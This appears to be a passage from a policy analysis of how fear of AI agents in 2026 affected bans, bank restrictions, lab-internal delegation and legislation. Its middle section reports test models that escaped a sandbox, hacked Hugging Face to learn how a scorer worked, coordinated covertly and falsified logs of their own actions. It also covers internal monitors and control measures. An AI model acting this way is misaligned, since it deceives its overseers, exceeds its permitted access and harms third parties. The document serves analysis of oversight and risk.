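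By late March, Meta's staff could use MyClaw, an internal agent the company had built with access to their files and chat logs, The Next Web (2026) reported. In September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for the public that runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Naver, which had blocked OpenClaw in February, was among the Korean companies expanding their use of Claude by June, Edaily reported.

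The best figures on replacements come from Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026). Cyberhaven also sells security software, but it recorded what people ran on their computers instead of asking them. Between January and June, the number of people using Claude's desktop app at Cyberhaven's customers grew more than thirteenfold from a small base. Some of them may have switched from rivals, since ChatGPT's desktop app lost a third of its users and Microsoft Copilot's lost four-fifths. The total number of users across the three apps still grew 43%. The share of developers using AI coding assistants rose from 49.5% in December to 60.5% in May, then slipped to 55.5% in June.

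So while firms were banning OpenClaw, their staff were handing more work to other agents. Cyberhaven published no figure for OpenClaw, so nobody can tell how many of the new users had switched from it. Most might have adopted the other products anyway. But there is no sign in the figures that alarm over OpenClaw reduced total delegation, as the third step of the brake argument requires. As with Cruise and Waymo, refusing one product still allowed its competitors to grow.

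### Whether the replacements were safer

Running an agent on a separate machine protects its owner but not other people. According to a post by Shambaugh copied on Longterm Wiki, the anonymous person who ran the agent that attacked him had put it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it couldn't leak their personal data. They also switched between models from several companies, none of which could see everything the agent was doing. They left it running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

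Isolation also makes an agent less useful. An agent on a spare computer with no private data lacks one part of Willison's trifecta, but it also can't sort its owner's email. Companies that want agents to do such work have to give them access to private data. CTech reported that Meta's MyClaw agents run on employees' own computers and can reach their chat, email and work files. They can also talk to other employees' agents. An approved agent like this may have more access to a company than a copy of OpenClaw that one employee installed in secret.

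Approved agents caused accidents too. Meta's security incident happened because a person trusted what the company's in-house agent wrote, not because the agent broke into anything. At Amazon's cloud business, someone gave an agent the wrong permissions, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

The approved agents had the advantage that someone was responsible for them. Meta knew which engineer had used the agent, could investigate the incident, and confirmed it to reporters, whereas Shambaugh had to wait for an anonymous stranger to come forward. Having someone responsible makes the next failure easier to prevent, but it does little to limit the damage from the first one unless the company also restricts what the agent can access.

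### Banning an agent with or without an alternative

Security companies often argue that bans alone fail. Sophos warns that banning agents without offering an alternative encourages staff to ignore the rule. TechRepublic's *OpenClaw, the Fastest-Adopted Software Ever, Is Also a Security Blind Spot* says that banning OpenClaw won't work, relying on a forecast by another security vendor. The advice to offer an alternative is plausible, since an employee with an approved agent gains less from a secret one. But these companies sell tools for supervising agents, and nobody seems to have compared bans that come with an alternative and bans that don't.

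Even if they are right, an alternative has a cost that they don't mention. Imagine two firms where 20 people want to use an agent. Both ban OpenClaw, but only one provides a supervised replacement. The numbers are invented:

| What the 20 employees do | Ban alone | Ban with an approved agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using agents | 14 | 2 |
| Use one in secret | 6 | 1 |
| Use the approved agent | 0 | 17 |

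The ban alone cuts the number of people delegating work to agents from 20 to six, all hidden from the employer. Offering an approved agent as well leaves 18 people delegating, only one of them in secret. Someone worried mainly about gradual disempowerment should therefore prefer the ban alone, as long as it lasts. The ban alone may also protect better against loss of control if the six secret agents can read only their owners' email while the 17 approved ones can change the company's live systems. But if the approved agents can work only on copies of files and need a person to release each change, the firm that allows them is probably safer.

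## July to November 2026: a rogue-agent intrusion and the restrictions that followed

Employers who banned OpenClaw in early 2026 mostly did so because they thought it was insecure. In July, companies got a stronger reason to distrust agents, when AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into another company's systems. By November, American banks were restricting both their customers' agents and the ones they had built themselves. Some of these restrictions were a direct response to the July attack, so there is evidence for the part of the brake argument that runs from an incident to a refusal to allow agents. It is much harder to tell whether people delegated less as a result.

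### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped their sandbox, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on the test. They had also got into four accounts on other online services. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had tested them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, so that it could measure their full ability.

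Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own models were the attackers until 20 July. So OpenAI had failed to stop its agents, and for about a week didn't know what they had done.

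OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and tightened the controls on its research systems, which slowed its research. GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available by late August.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a more detailed account that month. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying records of the actions and written reasoning of about 1,300 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test.

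METR also corrected OpenAI's initial report that the models had attacked Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. It found that the models could already produce the right answers by cheating, and that they attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They wrongly assumed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer.

Some of METR's findings should worry any firm that supervises agents by reading their logs. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, and they joined it anyway. They also looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records METR evaluated contained small falsifications. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which testing agents one at a time would probably not reveal.

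The investigation concentrated on one week in July and did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI could remove confidential details, and although METR took no payment, it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The records were so long that the investigators, despite having good reason to be wary of AI agents, had to delegate much of the reading to agents they describe as "often-unreliable".

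These agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and their activity declined as their test runs ended, so they were not a self-sustaining population like the one in the Rogue Replication Timeline. METR's main findings don't include any model setting up a copy of itself elsewhere and earning the money to keep it running. There seems to be no documented case of a population doing this.

### Rogue AI or a badly built test

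Some commentators objected to calling the models rogue. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that the real lesson was that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, wrote that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which had simply followed a logical path to an outside server. He noted that METR could not examine the safeguards, where an engineering failure would show up.

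Outside researchers who spoke to Scientific American made a milder version of this criticism. One thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the rest of the world, and another said the environment appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". OpenAI has partly conceded the point about monitoring. As Forlini notes, the company admits in its report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

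Other sceptics called the whole affair a marketing stunt, which is much less plausible. As Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replied, OpenAI lost control of its models, which hacked one of its partners, and the company didn't notice for several days.

The agents could have gone rogue even if the sandbox was badly built, and a weak sandbox helps explain how they got beyond OpenAI's control. Higgins's claim that the agents were coordinating as instructed goes beyond the evidence. OpenAI does train agents to communicate, according to Forlini, but METR found that these agents were supposed to be isolated from one another.

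What people blame affects what they refuse. Someone who blames AI agents in general may refuse to use any of them, while someone who blames OpenAI's engineering can buy from a competitor, as robotaxi passengers could after Cruise's accident, or build a better sandbox. Higgins quotes the writer Eryk Salvaggio, who worries that the people who build and deploy these systems will avoid responsibility by blaming the machine. That would be Elish's "moral crumple zone" in reverse, with the software absorbing blame that belongs to people.

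But the engineering explanation isn't very reassuring to a company that uses agents. OpenAI presumably knows more about containing its own models than a mid-sized bank does. If OpenAI could get this wrong, the bank has good reason to check its own systems, whether or not its managers believe in rogue AI.

### What the polls recorded before and after July

Many Americans disliked AI well before the attack, often for unrelated reasons. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) describes a February poll in which 45% expected AI to hurt the US economy and 17% expected it to help. In the same poll, 29% named electricity costs as their main worry and 21% named job losses. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published in March, reports that seven in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that Americans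 were using AI more while their opinion of it was getting worse.

Concern about jobs had grown most among the young. Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in late June whether AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. The share who thought so had risen since 2024 from 61% to 73% among adults under 30, and from 58% to 63% among those over 65. The interviews ended more than a week before the Hugging Face attack began, so the results were not a reaction to it, although Pew's article about them, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), came out on 18 August.

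Gallup (2026) presents a similar problem. The share of Americans who believed AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Gallup published the results by 29 July, about a week after OpenAI's announcement, so it probably did most or all of the interviews before the announcement. The share had been 40% in 2023, so the 2026 figure was a return to roughly its earlier level after two lower years.

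The closest thing to a direct comparison is a question about whether AI is advancing too quickly, which YouGov (2026) asked in May and YouGov asked again from 25 to 27 July, days after the announcement. At first sight concern fell, from 71% to 63%. But the May answers add up to 100% and the July answers to only 89%, presumably because the July figures include people who weren't sure. Leaving those people out removes the difference:

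| Pace of AI development | May | July, as published | July, without the remaining 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 71% | 63% | 71% |
| About right | 27% | 24% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The first news of the attack therefore seems to have had no measurable effect on answers to this question. It may have been too early to see one, since OpenAI's presentation at a security conference and METR's report, which made the coordination among the agents widely known, both came in August. People's opinions about the pace of AI are also only loosely related to their willingness to give an agent access to their bank accounts.

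Later polls suggest that concern grew. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a poll from 18 to 21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared the same week. At the end of the month, the Quinnipiac University Poll reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

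The timing is consistent with the attack having had an effect. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said of the university's results that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. People who fear criminals using AI could support stricter laws and still let an agent do their shopping.

A survey that repeated the same questions to similar samples would help separate these causes. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close, with about 1,300 people in each of two rounds, in February and March and in June and July. Both rounds ended before OpenAI's announcement, so they would be a good baseline for a third.

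The public may be most cautious about delegation. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. About 27% used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it decide high-stakes cases without supervision. People with these views could keep using AI as much as they do now and still object to a bank letting software approve loans on its own.

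### Banks and their customers' agents

In October, several large American banks announced or began restrictions on outside agents, meaning other companies' agents that customers use to manage their accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes the policies of three of these banks. The account of Morgan Stanley's policy comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Axios.

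| Bank | Policy on outside agents, October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Citi | Agents may not log in or make transactions, but some providers can have read-only access |
| Bank of America | Limits on access to deposits until it is clear who is liable for payments that AI authorises |
| JPMorgan Chase | Agents blocked from client accounts |
| Morgan Stanley | Outside agents blocked from its platforms |

JPMorgan cited the risk of rogue agents, so fear of agents in general, or at least the language of that fear, had reached people who could block them. The trade press also described the restrictions mainly as a security measure, as in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026).

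But the banks had other reasons. Bank of America wanted to settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake, a question that would exist even if no agent had ever escaped. Albu also reports that lenders had told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more. If an agent moved $20,000 from an account paying 0.1% interest to one paying 4%, the customer would earn an extra $780 a year and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds. Blocking agents therefore protects the bank from this loss as well as protecting customers from rogue agents.

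Commercial refusals of this kind also began before July. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Perplexity's shopping assistant. The attack on Hugging Face may have made the banks' restrictions tighter or easier to justify, but there is no way to tell how many would have happened anyway.

Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop* that the restrictions are hard to enforce because customers were giving agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks' rules forbid. The agent then looks much like the customer to the bank. One executive said the bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to tell whether an agent had a customer's permission or had gone rogue and got into the account by itself. Some banks had tracked agents that phoned their call centres or seemed to act without instructions from the customer. Almost all of this comes from anonymous sources, and a Morgan Stanley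 spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

Even good detection software would lock many ordinary customers out of their bank accounts. A bank might have a million logins a day, 10,000 of them from agents. If the software recognises 90% of the agents and mistakes only 1% of people for agents, it blocks 9,000 agents and 9,900 people. The bank could make the software less strict to block fewer people, but then more agents would get through.

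This is the hidden use that the displacement argument describes. It also puts other accounts at risk, because a rogue agent that logs in as an account's owner doesn't stand out when thousands of harmless agents do the same. If all its customers' agents identified themselves, a bank could treat any other automated login as an attack.

However, the agents were using customers' passwords before the October announcements, and the banks were partly reacting to those agents. So the reports show that hidden use exists, but not that hostility after July caused it. The displacement argument would be much better supported if agents stopped identifying themselves, or if more of them used customers' logins, after the banks began to block them. Perhaps only the banks could measure this, and only as well as their software can recognise an agent.

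Banks can reduce the incentive to hide by offering authorised access. Mills reports that most allow read-only access or are moving towards it. An agent with this access can see balances and transactions but can't move money, much like the budgeting apps that banks already allow. The customer typically approves the connection through the bank, so the agent doesn't need the password, and the bank knows which company is reading the account and can cut that company off.

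Read-only access also reduces what the customer delegates. An agent could check whether its owner can afford a washing machine, but it couldn't buy one by itself. Bank of America is slightly more permissive. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account, which would let an agent prepare the payment. Either arrangement keeps a human decision in each purchase, provided the customer reads the request before approving it.

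These routes won't satisfy everyone. Once read-only access is available, someone who wants help with a budget has little reason to hand over a password, but someone who wants an agent to pay bills during a long illness still has a reason to. The bank executives who spoke to Axios accepted that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground.

Agents could have their own identities, which Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, presents as an answer to many rogue-agent problems. A bank could then set a spending limit for a particular agent and trace its payments. An agent with a valid identity could still misbehave, and an agent would have no reason to identify itself to a bank that blocks every agent it recognises. Identities would therefore work better where banks permit agents than where they ban them.

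### Limits on the banks' own agents

The banks' treatment of their in-house agents is more clearly connected to the July attack. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized banks had tightened controls in response to OpenAI's escaped models, and that several banks had set up internal teams after the attack to examine their systems.

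Many of the new limits correspond to something that went wrong in July. OpenAI's agents behaved worst when they had a long time to work on a task that may have been impossible, and banks are now limiting how long an agent can work. The attackers used stolen login details, and banks are keeping passwords out of agents' reach and restricting the credentials agents receive. OpenAI's test environment turned out to have a way onto the internet, and banks are separating their test environments from the systems that run daily business. OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, and banks are trying to get better at spotting and stopping harmful activity.

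For example, a bank might use an agent to investigate payments that don't match its records. Before July, the agent could perhaps have searched several databases all night with one powerful login. Under the new limits, it might work for an hour on a copy of the relevant records, with a login that opens nothing else, and then stop until an employee restarts it. If it found a payment it couldn't explain, it would have less opportunity to look for the answer where it shouldn't.

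One of Reuters' sources said banks are also making backup plans so they can keep operating if they have to shut down an agent. This addresses the danger that a company can't switch off an agent because nobody else can do its work. A plan won't achieve much if the staff who would carry it out have left, but a bank that regularly practises working without its agents would have to keep some people who can do the agents' work.

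Going by these reports, the first two steps of the brake argument held better here than in the OpenClaw bans. An accident at one AI company made unrelated firms more cautious about agents in general, including their own, and those firms had the power to act. The third step, a fall in total delegation, is much less certain. A bank can give an agent a narrower login and still have it do the same job. That lowers the risk of loss of control but does little about gradual disempowerment, since people don't regain any work.

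The limits could even lead to more delegation. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants delegated more to an algorithm when they could adjust it. A bank's risk committee might approve ten well-contained agents after refusing one with broad access. Whether that is safer depends on how well the ten agents are contained and whether they can communicate, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents did.

One source told Reuters that the attack had a "chilling effect" on banks' adoption of the latest AI models. This is the most direct support for the idea that a rogue-agent incident slows adoption, but it is one anonymous person's opinion, with no figures. It is also about the latest models, and a bank that postpones an upgrade may keep delegating the same work to the model it already has.

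That kind of delay could still be useful. If a new model has an unexpected flaw, other users may discover it before the bank connects the model to anything important. But older models may be worse at the job, or easier for criminals to trick. And if every cautious firm waits for others to go first, most of the early experience will come from the least cautious firms.

The rest of Reuters' evidence is stronger but still limited. Four sources described the limits on what agents can access, but only one or two described some of the other measures. Reuters gives no count of how many banks have acted or how many agents they have restricted, so the report can show that the attack changed some banks' behaviour but not how much.

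Some organisations may respond to distrust of AI companies by running open-weight models, which anyone can download and use on their own computers. Hugging Face, an American company, was attacked by American models. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 to detect and respond to the attack.

A bank that ran an open-weight model could keep its data on its own machines and decide when to change versions, as it could with a well-controlled in-house agent. But no outside developer would watch for misuse, and the bank would have to build the kind of monitoring that OpenAI got wrong despite having far more experience. If many firms ran open-weight models, they would depend less on a few AI companies, but regulators would have many more places to inspect.

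### Whether people used AI less

The available figures show no sign that people gave up AI after July. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that Americans increasingly used AI at work and at home during 2025, and Cyberhaven recorded further growth among its customers' staff in the first half of 2026. In October, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that half of British people used AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust.

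These figures come from different countries and count different things, so they can't show whether growth slowed in the summer. They are also weak evidence about the use of agents, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe every week counts as a regular user but has delegated almost nothing.

Measures of AI adoption by companies can also miss restrictions on agents. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, and the Ramp AI Index tracks how many pay for it. A bank that takes an agent off its payment system but keeps it for summarising contracts still counts as a user in both, as does a bank that halves the time its agents can run. Either restriction could greatly affect the risk of loss of control without changing the adoption rate.

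Rising use would not refute the brake argument, which is about what would have happened without the hostility. Suppose 50% of firms used agents in June and 60% did in December. If 66% would have used them by December had OpenAI's models stayed in their sandbox, the attack kept six firms in every hundred from using agents. If only 60% would have, the attack had no effect, but the published figures would be the same.

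How quickly firms would have adopted agents without the bad news is particularly hard to estimate because AI models improved over the same months. Better models encourage firms to use agents, while bad news discourages them. Jarvis and colleagues could model what German power plants would have produced without the reactor closures, but nobody has a comparably reliable way to predict the adoption of a technology that keeps changing.

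A comparison group would help, but one is hard to find. Banks that restricted their agents may have been slower to adopt AI all along than banks that didn't, and both groups read the same news. Comparing countries has similar problems, since the attack made headlines around the world and countries differ in their rules and enthusiasm for AI.

Banks could learn more by using their own records to compare how many actions their agents took without human approval before and after the new limits, and to check whether employees took over the remaining work, another agent did it, or nobody did. A fall in unapproved actions at banks that imposed limits early, with no similar fall at those that imposed them later, would be decent evidence that the restrictions slowed delegation. The records would still miss any work that employees moved to agents on private accounts.

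## December 2026: which dangers the restrictions reach, and when hidden use cancels the gain

Nobody has measured how much the restrictions of 2026 reduced delegation, or how much delegation people hid because of them. But we can calculate how much hidden use would cancel the benefit. That amount is different for gradual disempowerment and for loss of control. Customers who refuse agents have almost no influence over the AI that laboratories use internally.

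### The break-even point

This calculation is an illustration with invented numbers. Let V be the number of tasks people delegate openly and H the number they delegate in secret. Let k be the risk of a hidden task relative to a visible one, so k = 3 means that a hidden task is three times as dangerous. (It is unrelated to the k that stood for the cost of getting caught.) Total risk is V + kH, and hostility lowers it only if

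fall in V > k × rise in H

Suppose people delegate 90 tasks openly and 10 in secret. After a scare, open tasks (V) fall by 34 to 56, and secret tasks (H) rise by 14 to 24. Total use drops by a fifth, from 100 to 80, but risk falls only if k, the risk of a secret task relative to an open one, is below 34 ÷ 14, or about 2.4.

Suppose total use drops by only 5%, with V at 71.25 and H at 23.75. V has fallen by 18.75 and H has risen by 13.75, so the limit on k is about 1.4.

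| Relative risk of a hidden task (k) | Total risk before | After a 20% drop in use | After a 5% drop in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| 2 | 110 | 104 | 118.75 |
| 3 | 120 | 128 | 142.5 |

Hidden use is almost the same after both drops, but people gave up delegating more tasks altogether after the first. Of the tasks they stopped delegating openly, they still delegated 41% in secret after the first drop and 73% after the second. The limit on k is one divided by the share delegated in secret. For the imaginary firm whose staff secretly ran 30 of 100 invoices through a private account after a ban, the limit would be about 3.3.

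### Why k differs between the two dangers

For gradual disempowerment, k is probably near 1. An agent that chooses a company's suppliers replaces human judgement whether or not the managers know about it. An employee who secretly uses an agent keeps her salary, and her employer still believes it needs her, which suggests a k slightly below 1. But hidden automation also makes the loss of influence harder to notice, so people may react too late, which suggests a slightly higher k.

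For loss of control, k could be much higher, because hidden agents often run without limits or records and make rogue logins harder to spot. But k can be below 1 here too, if the hidden agent has less access than the approved one. k is an average over hidden agents that vary widely, and a few with dangerous access could account for most of the risk.

If k is 1 for gradual disempowerment and 3 for loss of control, the 20% drop in use lowers the first risk by 20% and raises the second by about 7%. Hostility could therefore reduce one danger and increase the other. A firm could avoid this by making hidden agents less dangerous, for instance by giving each employee a login that opens only what they need. This lowers k even if the firm never finds any hidden agents.

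### What the calculation leaves out

The formula adds up risks as if every task contributed a little, but some dangers may have thresholds. Strikes might stay effective until employers have automated most of a trade, then quite suddenly become ineffective. A rogue AI might need only one account with authority over a cloud provider. A 5% drop in delegation could matter a great deal near a threshold, even though a 20% drop might change nothing far from one.

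The formula also compares only one moment before the scare with one moment after it, so a three-month ban looks as good as a ten-year one. Hidden use may also change over time, shrinking as employers learn to detect it or growing as staff learn to avoid detection.

Finally, people who stop using agents lose practice in supervising them. This could make each visible task riskier once the firm lifts its ban, though the formula fixes that risk at 1. On the other hand, staff who have kept reconciling payments by hand are better placed to notice when an agent does it wrong.

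### AI use inside the laboratories

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an OpenAI test and no customer was using them, so a boycott by every American bank would not have stopped the test.

AI companies also delegate much of their own research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out ways to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) gives the main results. Anthropic's model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work,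 but did none of it fully autonomously.

Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages, then sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 kinds. Claude investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded how autonomous the AI had been. Grading errors could make the 26% too high or too low, but are unlikely to explain the whole rise since February.

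Software also does most of the supervision. One monitoring system checks what agents are about to do and can block it. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses misbehavior. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week, of which roughly 50 reach a human reviewer.

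Claude writes most of Anthropic's code too. In June the share was 80%, and human review of code had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By October the share had risen to 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), which drew on the documents for Anthropic's initial public offering. Research hasn't necessarily sped up as much as coding. In the discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, one participant says they can test more product ideas than before but find good ones about as often.

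A better measure of speed comes from METR, which spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the acceleration (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the most informative evidence to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

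METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but judged that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

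V and H count only what customers and their staff delegate, so they exclude this use. Hostility doesn't create it, and refusing to buy agents doesn't directly reduce it. If AI use inside laboratories carried three times the risk of all customers' use together, a 20% cut in the risk from customers' use would lower the total by only 5%.

### Whether lost sales would starve development

Customers might still slow AI companies indirectly. If enough of them stopped buying, the companies would have less money for computing power and would develop new models more slowly. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the opposite case, in which higher revenue pays for more computing power, which keeps growth going. By Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing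 at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

A company growing that fast can quickly make up for lost sales. If hostility cut its annual growth from eightfold to sixfold, its sales at the end of the year would be a quarter lower than without the hostility. But if the company kept growing sixfold, it would reach the higher figure about two months later. Hostility would have to last for years, or reduce growth far more than this, to hold back spending on new models for long.

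Anthropic's flotation in November tested whether investors would still pay for development. On 17 November, Anthropic offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), which would have raised $58 billion to $64 billion. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the company began trading two days later, after a sale that raised $81 billion. The sale came four months after OpenAI announced that its models had escaped, and only weeks after the big banks restricted outside agents.

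Anthropic wasn't short of money before the sale either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Investors pay for the sales they expect over many years, so a short period of weak sales need not reduce what a laboratory can spend.

A plausible boycott would also be small by comparison. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that business users who don't write code bring in less than $75 a month each on average. If a frightened bank cancelled 10,000 such accounts, Anthropic would lose less than $9 million a year. Large customers matter more. About 11,900 spend over $100,000, and LeMagIT lists their volatility among the risks to the company, along with its commitments to pay for infrastructure. Mowshowitz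 puts the commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. With obligations that large, Anthropic could survive a short scare but might struggle in a long slump.

The flotation is an imperfect test because the models that escaped belonged to OpenAI. Some investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because they thought it was the more careful company, much as Waymo grew after Cruise took its cars off the road. Anthropic's growth also slowed in the third quarter, just after the attack. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again, and there is no evidence that fear of agents caused the slowdown.

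Lost sales could also speed up research. AI companies use the same kind of chips to serve customers and to run experiments. If customers left suddenly, a company that had already paid for its chips could use the idle ones to develop the next model.

### What a delay is worth

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Ortutay reports that pressure on the industry had grown after incidents in which AI models appeared to evade human instructions, but Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay.

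The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of data. Because other research continues, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says this is probably a slight underestimate.

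Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures are not independent confirmation.

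| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | No estimate |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later; nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later; nearly all office work 3.5–5 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

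A wait that applies to each new model has a larger effect than a single delay, because researchers fall slightly further behind each time. They can still keep working with the best model they already have.

Six weeks of hostility from customers can be worth more than two or three days, because the forecasts concern when AI becomes capable of something, while slower adoption changes how much work people hand to AI that already exists. If a bank keeps an agent away from its payment system for six weeks, it avoids that agent's mistakes during that time, whatever the laboratories do in the meantime. But the bank's caution delays the arrival of a dangerous model only through lost sales, and that effect is weak.

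The reasoning does carry over in one respect, which is that delaying a single step achieves little if everything around it continues. A bank that postpones its payment agent but keeps dismissing payment clerks will be nearly as dependent on AI when the delay ends as it would have been without the delay.

People disagree about how much time is needed. In a passage that Gould and Bostock quote from his September essay, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. On either view, a scare that fades after a few months can't give people enough time to work out how to control advanced AI. It could still help against gradual disempowerment, which has no single deadline, because people keep their work and bargaining power for as long as the restrictions last. During a delay, people may also learn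 how dangerous a technology is, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

The training delay is also evidence about whether a company can hold back without losing its investors. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did, and that it saw automating AI research as necessary to keep up with rivals. A month later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have noticed how little the delay would cost.

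### From hostility to legislation

Laws could constrain the laboratories in ways that customers can't. Fear of rogue agents reached Congress quickly. On 30 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". METR's president, Chris Painter, testified about the attack on Hugging Face and how to anticipate others (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, METR, 2026).

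Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Congress might respond to those complaints by restricting data centres or protecting children, without restricting agents. President Trump would also have to sign any ordinary bill, and Chan and Huamani note that his administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves.

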